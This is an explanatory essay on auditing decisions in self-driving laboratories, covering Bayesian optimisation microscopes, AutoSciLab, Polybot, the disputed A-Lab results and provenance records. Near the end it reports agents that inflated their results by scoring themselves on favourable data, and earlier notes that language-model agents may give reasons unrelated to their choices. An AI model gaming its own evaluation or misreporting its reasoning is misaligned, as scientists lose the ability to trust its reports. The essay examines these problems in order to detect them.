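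It does this with deep kernel learning. A neural network compresses the image patch around each point into a few numbers, and a Gaussian process uses those numbers to predict one feature of the curve, such as the area inside the loop. An acquisition function then scores the points to select the next one. A scientist can still compare the scores of two points exactly, but she can't tell from the network why it represents two patches as similar.

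Liu and colleagues therefore examined the run as a whole after 200 measurements, which they call forensics. They tracked several things:

- **Regret:** the difference between what the model predicted at each step and what the final model predicts.
- **Learning curve:** how the model's uncertainty changed during the run.
- **Trajectory:** where the chosen points lay on the image, and which kinds of domain pattern they covered.
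- **Counterfactual target:** how useful the same points would have been if the software had been looking for a different feature of the curve.

Many of the points were on boundaries between large domains, and few were in the fine stripes that covered most of the surface. Points chosen for the area of the loop were about as useful for predicting its height, but the results differed slightly for the voltage needed to switch the polarisation. Liu and colleagues suggest that area and height depend on the same physical mechanism.

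They also suggest that the stripes got few measurements because the loop area was unremarkable there. That may be true, but the trajectory only shows that the model *predicted* little of interest in the stripes. The final model can't independently confirm that prediction, because it learned from the same 200 points. Liu and colleagues could compare it with a model trained on every point because they ran the study on an existing, complete dataset. A laboratory exploring a new sample has no such dataset.

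High regret doesn't show that a choice was unreasonable, because the software may have made the best choice given what it had measured by then. Regret is therefore more useful for finding when the model learned most than for explaining a single measurement. It was also very noisy in this study.

Liu and colleagues propose that the software keep making the fast decisions about individual points, while a person occasionally pauses the run and changes the rules. The person could choose a different feature of the curve, change the acquisition function or its exploration weight, or add random measurements. This might be useful if all the points cluster in one part of the image, because the cause may be a tilt in the instrument rather than anything interesting in the sample.

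### When noise looks interesting

*Quality-Controlled Active Learning via Gaussian Processes for Robust Structure—Property Learning* (Chowdhury, Narasimha and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rule that sounds reasonable can lead a microscope to choose bad measurements. One model predicts the curve at each point from the image, and a second predicts how large the first model's error will be. The microscope measures where the predicted error is largest, because the first model should have most to learn there. But noisy curves are also hard to predict, so the rule favours points where the measurements are poor.

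To test this, they added noise to about 30% of an existing dataset, concentrated in one region. After the last round of measurements, the average squared error on clean data was higher when the software had chosen the supposedly informative points, those with the highest predicted error (0.0394), than when it had chosen points at random (0.0355). The explanation "the predicted error was highest here" would have been faithful every time, but a scientist who accepted it would have let the microscope keep choosing points this way.

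Their remedy, ActiveQC, adds a quality check. It measures how well each curve fits a physical model of vibration, uses a Gaussian process to predict the fit at unmeasured points, and excludes points where the predicted fit is too poor. This reduced the error to 0.0307. The paper also displays the parts of the acquisition score as separate maps, so a scientist can see which part made a point attractive. The score gives a weight of 0.90 to the predicted error, 0.05 to the point's distance from earlier measurements, and 0.05 to how typical the point is of those still unmeasured.

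Chowdhury and colleagues also ran ActiveQC on a working microscope, using it to choose measurements in three regions and choosing at random in three others. They could compare the results only qualitatively, because the voltages change the material and so they could not test both methods on the same region. An expert set the quality threshold at each stage after looking at the curves. ActiveQC's choices therefore depended partly on the expert's judgement, and nobody could reconstruct those choices without knowing the thresholds.

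### AutoSciLab and the readable equation

Some researchers want an autonomous laboratory to produce an explanation of nature as well as good results. Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSciLab*, present a system with four steps:

1. A neural network generates candidate experiments, including some unlike those it was trained on, and represents each by a few numbers.
2. A Gaussian process and an acquisition function search these numbers for promising experiments.
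3. A second network describes the chosen experiments with a new, small set of variables. Its training pushes some of them to rise and fall with quantities that physicists already consider relevant.
4. An equation learner, a network built from functions common in physics, such as squares and sines, relates the new variables to the result. The software removes weak connections until a short equation is left.

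Desai and colleagues first tested the system on known physics. It recovered the formula for the maximum height of a projectile, $H = u_y^2/2g$, where $u_y$ is the initial upward speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. But the researchers had set the second step to look for paths with an acceleration of *g*, and the third to find a variable related to $u_y$.

The other known problem was the Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. A transformed measure of magnetisation exactly equals sinh(2β), where β is the inverse temperature, and the system found a close match, 1.01 sinh(1.96β) + 0.1β − 0.1. But the researchers supplied the transformation, which is the one that turns the known formula into sinh(2β), and they skipped the first and third steps. These tests show that parts of the system work, but not that it could have discovered either law without help.

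The third problem had no known answer. Certain surfaces covered in tiny optical structures can send out light in a chosen direction if another light shines on them in the right pattern. AutoSciLab found patterns that sent three to four times as much of the light in the intended direction as those in its training data, and it needed about a tenth as many experiments as a standard search method. In this comparison, the results came from a neural network instead of a physical experiment. Desai and colleagues report that the search also found promising patterns with noisy laboratory data.

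The system summarised what it had found in an equation for the directivity *D*, the share of light that goes the right way on the paper's scale:

$$D = 0.0467z_1^2 - 0.0265z_2^2 - 0.175z_1 - 0.0955z_1z_2 + 0.22z_2 + 2.707$$

A physicist can work with this equation. If $z_2$ is 0, for example, directivity falls until $z_1$ reaches about 1.9 and then rises. It is harder to say what a $z_1$ of 1.9 looks like, because $z_1$ is a neural network output that correlates with the local slope of the light pattern but isn't identical to it. The equation also doesn't explain why AutoSciLab ran any particular experiment, because the second step chose the experiments using unnamed numbers from the first network.

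### An advisor that watches the run

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago took a different approach by giving scientists information about when to change the method. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "AI advisor" for Polybot, a robotic laboratory that makes thin polymer films and tests them in transistors. The researchers wanted a film that conducts both ions and electrons well. Four settings, including coating speed and temperature, gave 4,320 possible experiments.

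Polybot began with 21 combinations of settings spread over the range, then used a Gaussian process with expected improvement to choose the next ones. The films got better for 12 trials and then stopped improving. The advisor, which checks for trends and retrains several prediction models after each result, detected this. It reported that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, now predicted the results best. It also used Shapley values to show which settings mattered most. The researchers switched to the random forest and narrowed the range of settings.

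About 20 trials later, Polybot made its best film, which scored about 30% higher than the best one found with the Gaussian process and 150% higher than films made by spin-coating, a common method. The whole search took 64 trials. When the researchers kept using the Gaussian process for comparison, performance continued to decline.

The switch therefore seems to have helped, though this was one search with one material. It is less clear that a person needed to make the switch. The advisor had already identified the random forest as the better model, and the paper doesn't compare the researchers' decision with software that switches automatically. The University of Chicago article *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control* (Dailing, 2025) quotes Chan saying that the interaction is still "mostly one-way". The advisor informs people but doesn't yet learn from what they do.

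An intervention like this also changes how later choices should be explained. Suppose the researchers had excluded temperatures above 150 °C, and a colleague asked why Polybot never tried 170 °C after that. The acquisition function would not explain it, because it would not have ranked films above that limit. The colleague would need to know who excluded them and what the advisor was showing at the time. If the researchers based the exclusion on a Shapley value, that value described a model trained on only a few dozen films.

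### When a language model gives the reason

In some newer laboratories, a language model chooses the next experiment. *La Agente Óptima* mentions Coscientist, an agent based on GPT-4 that planned and ran chemistry experiments, and a project that connected GPT-5 to a remotely operated laboratory for six rounds of protein-synthesis experiments. Such agents can save a lot of time. In a catalysis project the paper cites, people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent spent about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast.

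If asked why it made film B, an agent might answer that the last three results suggest higher temperatures help the polymer chains line up. This is more informative than a comparison of 0.90 with 0.85 because it gives a reason to expect B to be good. But as with the reasoning traces of driving models, the text may have had little to do with the choice.

Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language-model agents use experimental results at all. The agents chose experiments in genetics and chemistry, and classical methods, including Gaussian processes, consistently outperformed them. Replacing the true outcomes with randomly shuffled ones did not make the agents perform worse, so if one of them had cited its last three results as the reason for a choice, that reason would have been suspect.

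In *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), an agent passes the test only if it selects different experiments when someone shuffles the results. Passing doesn't prove that its stated reasons are true, because the agent might respond to the results in a way that its text doesn't mention. A Bayesian optimiser with a very large λ could also fail, since its choices would depend almost entirely on uncertainty, which the measured values affect only through the kernel. A scientist can see this from λ, whereas the text of an agent that fails might describe results that it ignored.

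Language models may have improved since then, or some tasks may suit them better. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026) had a robot mix dyes to match a target colour, measured by how much light the mixture absorbed at each wavelength. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimisation. It may have made good use of earlier results, or started with better guesses because its training data included information about dyes. Shuffling the results would help to distinguish these explanations.

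Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, argue that a laboratory needs decisions people can audit and reproduce, not just plausible text. They suggest that the language model propose actions and that separate tools check and execute them. Checking actions also matters for safety because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

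Slautin, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical automation of scanning probe microscopy through agentic orchestration and algorithmic control*, built a microscope along these lines. They asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to determine how a ceramic's domains affect the switching of its polarisation. The agent wrote code that turned the first scan into three maps: polarisation state, closeness to a domain wall, and local variation in the signal. Before each measurement, it chose a map and asked for a high value, a low value or a varied sample. A fixed algorithm then picked the exact point, avoiding unreliable areas and points close to earlier measurements.

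When Slautin and colleagues rebuilt the algorithm and ran it on the saved maps, it picked exactly the same point for 11 of the 13 measurements. Without the map of unreliable areas, 10 of the 13 points would have been different. A scientist can therefore rerun the algorithm to find out why the microscope measured one point rather than another, but she has only the agent's text to explain why it targeted a low polarisation value in the first place.

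Some of that text can be checked against the maps. Three times, the agent requested a point with low polarisation that was also far from a domain wall, to separate the effects of polarisation and wall proximity. No usable point in the image had both properties, and a simple search of the maps would have shown this before the first attempt. The agent later listed the missing comparison as a limitation and ended the experiment after 14 decisions.

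To test whether this aim led to the three requests, researchers could add an invented measurement of the missing kind to the saved evidence and see whether the agent still requests one. Slautin and colleagues point out that archived runs allow controlled tests like this without using the microscope again.

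## Decision records and the validation of scientific results

Even if a scientist knows exactly why an autonomous laboratory ran each experiment, its results can still be wrong. Suppose a laboratory reports that a plastic film coated at 120 °C conducts electricity twice as well as one coated at 80 °C, and concludes that hotter coating is better. Someone who wants to validate this might mean any of three things:

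- The robot did the experiment as reported. The plate really was at 120 °C, for example, and the film came from the stated batch of plastic.
- The result is correct. The film really does conduct twice as well, and the difference didn't come from a loose contact or a mistake in the analysis.
- The choice of experiments didn't bias the conclusion. If the software tried high temperatures only with slow coating, the speed might explain the difference.

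A scientist needs the robot's commands and sensor readings, not the reasons for its decisions, to check whether it did what the laboratory reported. Checking whether the result is correct requires another measurement or a new analysis. A record of reasons might suggest what to measure again, but it can't replace the measurement. The record helps most with bias, because the scientist can't correct for how the software chose its experiments without knowing how it chose them.

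In an invented example, a microscope searches for strong responses on a surface that is 90% stripes, with a response of 1, and 10% boundaries, with an average response of 3. The average over the whole surface is 1.2. If the software takes 40 of its 50 measurements on boundaries, the measurements average about 2.6, although each is correct. A scientist with a map of the surface can average the stripes and boundaries separately and weight them by area, which gives 1.2 again. But if the software also picked the boundary points where it predicted the strongest response, the boundary average is probably too high as well, and she would need the selection rule to know that.

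### When opacity does no harm

Some philosophers doubt that scientists can do good science with models nobody understands. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, replies that this pessimism comes from not looking at how scientists use the models. The reply relies on a traditional distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, which is the evidence that the idea is right. The argument goes roughly like this:

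1. A scientist can use a model's output as a suggestion about what to test, or as evidence for a claim.
2. If the output is only a suggestion, the evidence for the claim comes from somewhere else, such as an experiment.
3. The strength of that evidence doesn't depend on where the suggestion came from.
4. Therefore, scientists can be justified in accepting the claim without understanding the model.

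If a neural network suggests a coating temperature and three other laboratories then measure high conductivity in films made at that temperature, scientists can accept the result without knowing why the network suggested it. The measurements would support the result just as well if someone had picked the temperature at random.

This seems right for a claim about one film. It is less convincing for a claim about a whole set of experiments, such as "no film made above 150 °C conducts well". The network selected which films the robot made above that temperature, so its choices affect how strong the evidence is.

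Opacity can also be a disadvantage even when it does not weaken the evidence. Mengaldo argues in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* that scientists can form new hypotheses by finding out which data a successful model relies on. In the paper's thought experiment, a network predicts heatwaves in Indochina mainly from rising temperatures over the previous two days, which meteorologists would expect. If it had relied on unexpected data, they would have had something to investigate. Mengaldo acknowledges that this works only if the explanation of the model is accurate.

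Duede's argument doesn't cover models whose output is itself the evidence. Many autonomous laboratories use models this way, because their software interprets measurements as well as choosing experiments.

### Adam's record in formal logic

*The Automation of Science* (Ross King and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a "robot scientist" that studied yeast. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously.

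Biologists knew that yeast had certain enzymes, but not which genes encoded them. Adam generated hypotheses about the genes, selected yeast strains that lacked them, grew the strains with different nutrients and compared their growth with that of normal yeast. It tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its measurements supported 12 of the hypotheses.

King's team described all of this in a logical language. In a much simplified form, one step might be

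$$\text{encodes}(g, e) \wedge \text{makes}(e, m) \Rightarrow \text{helps}(m, \text{strain without } g)$$

which means that if gene *g* encodes enzyme *e*, and *e* makes nutrient *m*, then adding *m* should help a strain that lacks *g*. The full description had more than 10,000 parts, nested ten levels deep, and linked the research to 6.6 million measurements of how much yeast had grown.

With a record like this, a program can check whether a hypothesis implies the prediction that Adam tested. This check can't prove the hypothesis, because the nutrient might help the strain for another reason. It also can't show that the growth measurements were accurate.

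Ding and colleagues say that machine-readable records made the claims of Adam and related systems auditable by design. The records do make the reasoning auditable, but King's team confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments, which are better evidence that Adam was right. Those experiments would have been just as convincing if an opaque network had proposed the genes.

### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

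The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, makes inorganic compounds by mixing powders and heating them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) presented it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* as a way to make materials that other software had predicted. According to Chemistry World (2024), the original claim was that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of independent operation, a success rate of 71%.

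Models trained on published recipes suggest the first ingredients and temperatures. Duede's argument applies to these models, because a bad suggestion only wastes an experiment. After heating, an instrument measures how the powder scatters X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software then decides what the powder contains. The supplement to the paper, which now has the title *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes how:

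1. Researchers calculate the crystal structure of each target. Calculated crystals have volumes about 4% too large on average, so a group of neural networks corrects their size.
2. Another neural network, trained on patterns that include these structures, identifies the compounds in the measured pattern.
3. A program trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the proportions of the compounds, the dimensions of their crystals and other values until the calculated pattern fits the measured one. This is an automated version of a standard technique called Rietveld refinement.

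The developers trained the refinement program on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This is very little testing for a program that helped decide whether 58 different targets had succeeded. They rewarded the program for fitting a pattern closely, but a close fit shows only that the assumed compounds could have produced the pattern and doesn't rule out other compounds.

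Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis soon after publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then examined it in detail in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

Their main objection concerns compositional disorder, in which different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. According to Palgrave, none of the A-Lab's calculated structures allowed for it. The software could therefore mistake a known disordered compound for a new, ordered one. Leeman and colleagues concluded that this had probably happened with two-thirds of the claimed successes. Palgrave also told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at the level of a complete beginner, and that the A-Lab had probably discovered nothing.

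Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's early criticism in December 2023 with further data that, he argued, confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That was a reasonable aim, but a claim to have made 41 compounds needs the same evidence whether a person or a program does the analysis.

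*Nature* later published a correction by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Author Correction*. The team had reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked the new analysis. It confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from X-ray data alone, so the paper no longer counts them. The team also removed a compound it had mistakenly included in the training data, which probably explains why it checked 40 successes instead of 41. If that leaves 57 targets, the success rate is now 63%.

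The correction also says that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. It doesn't say how many of the 36 compounds are versions of known disordered ones, so it neither confirms nor refutes the critics' estimate of two-thirds.

### What better records could have shown

The A-Lab's reasons for choosing experiments are unusually easy to follow. For the target CaFe₂P₂O₉, the first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C, and calcium phosphate and iron phosphate at 800 °C. The algorithm calculated that these two compounds would release little energy by reacting further, so it tried new combinations of ingredients. One combination produced a different intermediate compound at 900 °C, which would release about ten times as much energy. At 1,000 °C, the same combination produced a sample that was 75% target, and the A-Lab stopped because the yield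 was over 50%.

Each of these reasons depends on the software's identification of what was in the powder. If the software had mistaken another compound for iron phosphate, the algorithm would still have changed the ingredients for the reason given, but that reason would have been based on a misidentification. Detailed records of the algorithm's choices therefore couldn't resolve the dispute over what the A-Lab had made. A list of the structures the software could choose from would have been more useful, because a chemist might have noticed that it contained no disordered ones.

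Records of the choices do help with judging the success rate. Suppose five recipes each have a true yield of 45%, and the measured yields have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Each recipe then has a 16% chance of appearing to exceed 50%, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is

$$1 - 0.84^5 \approx 58\%$$

A scientist who learns only about the successful recipe can't allow for this. She needs to know how many recipes the laboratory tried and that it stopped at the first success.

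Reported failures also depend on the choices. The A-Lab skipped most of the 72 possible combinations of ingredients and temperature for CaTiNiP₂O₉ because it found that all the ingredients led to one of two sets of intermediate compounds, and neither set reacted further. If the software had wrongly treated two different intermediates as the same, it might have skipped a recipe that worked. Szymanski and colleagues also retried six targets at higher temperatures, and reground and reheated the samples for five others. One target in each group then succeeded, so some of the failures were due to the original settings.

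An accurate log of what the robots did can also give a false idea of what was in the furnace. For one target, the ingredients contained 0.66 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom, but a measurement of the heated product found only 0.37. Some of the phosphorus had probably evaporated.

### SDL-Traj and the heater that never got hot

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a format called SDL-Traj for recording what a laboratory's machines do. They want it to follow PROV-O, a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. PROV-O describes entities (such as data files), activities (such as measurements), agents (people or software), and the relations between them, such as which activity generated a file and who was responsible.

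Suppose software tells a heater to hold a sample at 120 °C. An ordinary log might contain only the command. SDL-Traj would contain separate events for the proposal, the safety check, the sending of the command, the heater's acknowledgement, and the confirmation that the temperature had stabilised. A sixth type of event covers corrective action after a failure. Each event would have its own identifier, a label for the task attempt it belongs to, and links to the earlier events that led to it. It would also record the kind of device ("heater"), the operation ("set"), the settings ("120 °C") and the outcome. It would store two times, one from the controlling computer and one from the device, because clocks drift and messages can arrive out of order.

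If the sample never reached 120 °C, an investigator could tell whether the software had proposed the wrong temperature, the safety check had blocked the command or the heater had failed. Measurements would include their units, calibration version and a warning if they were out of date. These details would help establish whether the laboratory did an experiment as reported.

The decision record would help less with bias, because its required fields include the reason for approving or blocking an action, but not the model's reason for proposing it or the alternatives that the model evaluated and didn't propose.

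Most of this is still a plan. Zhang and colleagues have built the software that controls the devices and a database that stores commands, device events and the raw data sent between machines. They haven't finished or tested SDL-Traj, its translation into PROV-O or the replay of recorded experiments, and they haven't trained the model meant to run the laboratory. The database stores when it received each event, but they note that this isn't enough to establish what caused what across different devices. Someone with privileged access could also alter the records.

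### Three traces and what old files leave out

*Beyond FAIR Data* (Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing an experiment's history into three linked records. The Sample Trace covers what happened to the specimen, including how people prepared or changed it. The Instrument Trace covers the state of the instrument and everything it did. The Decision Trace covers how people or software chose each next step.

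To find out how much of this information laboratories already store, researchers analysed 118,298 records that a scanning probe microscope had saved between 2023 and 2026. They could reconstruct a lot from the files, including 1,223 working sessions and 359 points at which someone may have changed or recalibrated the probe. But only about 20% of the records identified the material. About half of the measuring time was outside normal working hours, and the files didn't show whether a person or a program was in control.

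Such gaps can lead to false results. For example, the microscope's operating frequency seemed to depend on the temperature of the room until Kalinin and colleagues separated the records by the state of the probe and its contact with the surface. Temperature then explained at most 6% of the variation within the main groups. The laboratory also studied each material in blocks of weeks or months, so an apparent trend over time may only be a change of sample.

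The files contained almost no reasons for decisions. In sessions that people seemed to be running, 32% of the measuring time went on retries, in which the operator scanned the same area again with different settings. Presumably the earlier image wasn't good enough, but nobody had recorded why. If the operator stopped when the image looked as expected, this could bias the results without leaving any sign in the files.

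Kalinin and colleagues conclude that laboratories have to record the reasons for decisions at the time they are made. For decisions by software, they propose storing the goal, the evidence, the reward or objective, the possible actions, the uncertainty or usefulness of those actions, the chosen action, the time the decision took, any human override and the outcome. People would only have to explain important choices, such as picking a region or ending an experiment.

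A laboratory that uses an acquisition function could recalculate the ranking of the candidates from the entry if it included the function and all its inputs. For a language model, the same fields could contain text that had little to do with its choice. The paper demonstrates only that an Instrument Trace can be reconstructed from old files. Nobody has yet used the proposed Decision Trace to validate a result, and the study didn't link the microscope's files to separate records of the samples.

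### Who decided what at an X-ray beamline

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, recorded decisions as people and software made them. Their three experiments took more than 50 active hours in total at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. One scientist worked with a team of AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Code to map how tiny crystals are arranged in thin films. A lead agent assigned work to agents that operated the instrument, analysed data, set up the software that chose measurement points, and displayed the results.

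The system kept every message. Afterwards, a separate program that uses language models reconstructed who had contributed what:

1. It labels each message by its purpose, without using the sender's identity.
2. It extracts four kinds of event: ideas, decisions, findings and corrections.
3. It links each decision to the ideas and findings behind it, and each correction to the original error and the fix. A link counts only if two of three verifiers accept it.
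4. It links decisions to the changes that agents made in the computer code, and those changes to later findings.

The lead agent made 53–58% of the decisions and the scientist 31–38%. When someone other than the proposer decided on an idea, the scientist made the decision slightly more than half the time. More than one participant was involved in making, noticing or fixing the error in 59–68% of corrections.

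One of these errors shows why a record of settings isn't enough. The scientist wanted the microscopic map to have steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that this was the setting. But the scientist saw on the plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart. The agent that chose the measurement points found that the code didn't apply the setting correctly, and fixed the code. Anyone who checked only the configuration would have thought the experiment had run as intended.

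The scientist also noticed that the software had begun to favour one type of crystal arrangement over the one under study, and the agents corrected the bias. The agents, in turn, caught mistakes by the scientist, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. Another scientist can use the messages to find which measurements came before a correction and decide whether to exclude them.

The reconstruction is more reliable for overall shares than for single decisions. A human annotator accepted 62–86% of the sampled chains of events, depending on the type, and two OpenAI models accepted 79–94%. The share of decisions that drew on another participant's input falls from 42–52% to 37–46% when only the chains that both models accepted are counted. If a result depends on one disputed decision, a scientist should read the original messages.

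The audit also covers only errors that somebody noticed. It doesn't test whether the final maps are correct or whether the agents' stated reasons were the real ones. Luthra and colleagues point out that all three experiments involved the same scientist, beamline and agent platform, so other teams might divide the work very differently.

Computational research provides some evidence that such records help people find errors. Luthra and colleagues cite a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, which found that failures in automated research were often hard to detect from the finished paper but much easier to detect with the full record and code. Luthra and colleagues also cite work by Zhong and colleagues in which AI agents inflated their results when they could score themselves, for instance by testing on a favourable part of the data. Zhong's team responded by having a separate agent score the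 results on data that the first agent had not used. Separate scoring is also a remedy for the problem at the A-Lab, where the same system made the samples and decided whether they were successes.

Other scientists do not always have access to these records. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, most of them for computational work, and found that 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Luthra and colleagues have published their audit definitions and an edited excerpt from one experiment, and the full audit data are available on request, subject to the facility's security policy.
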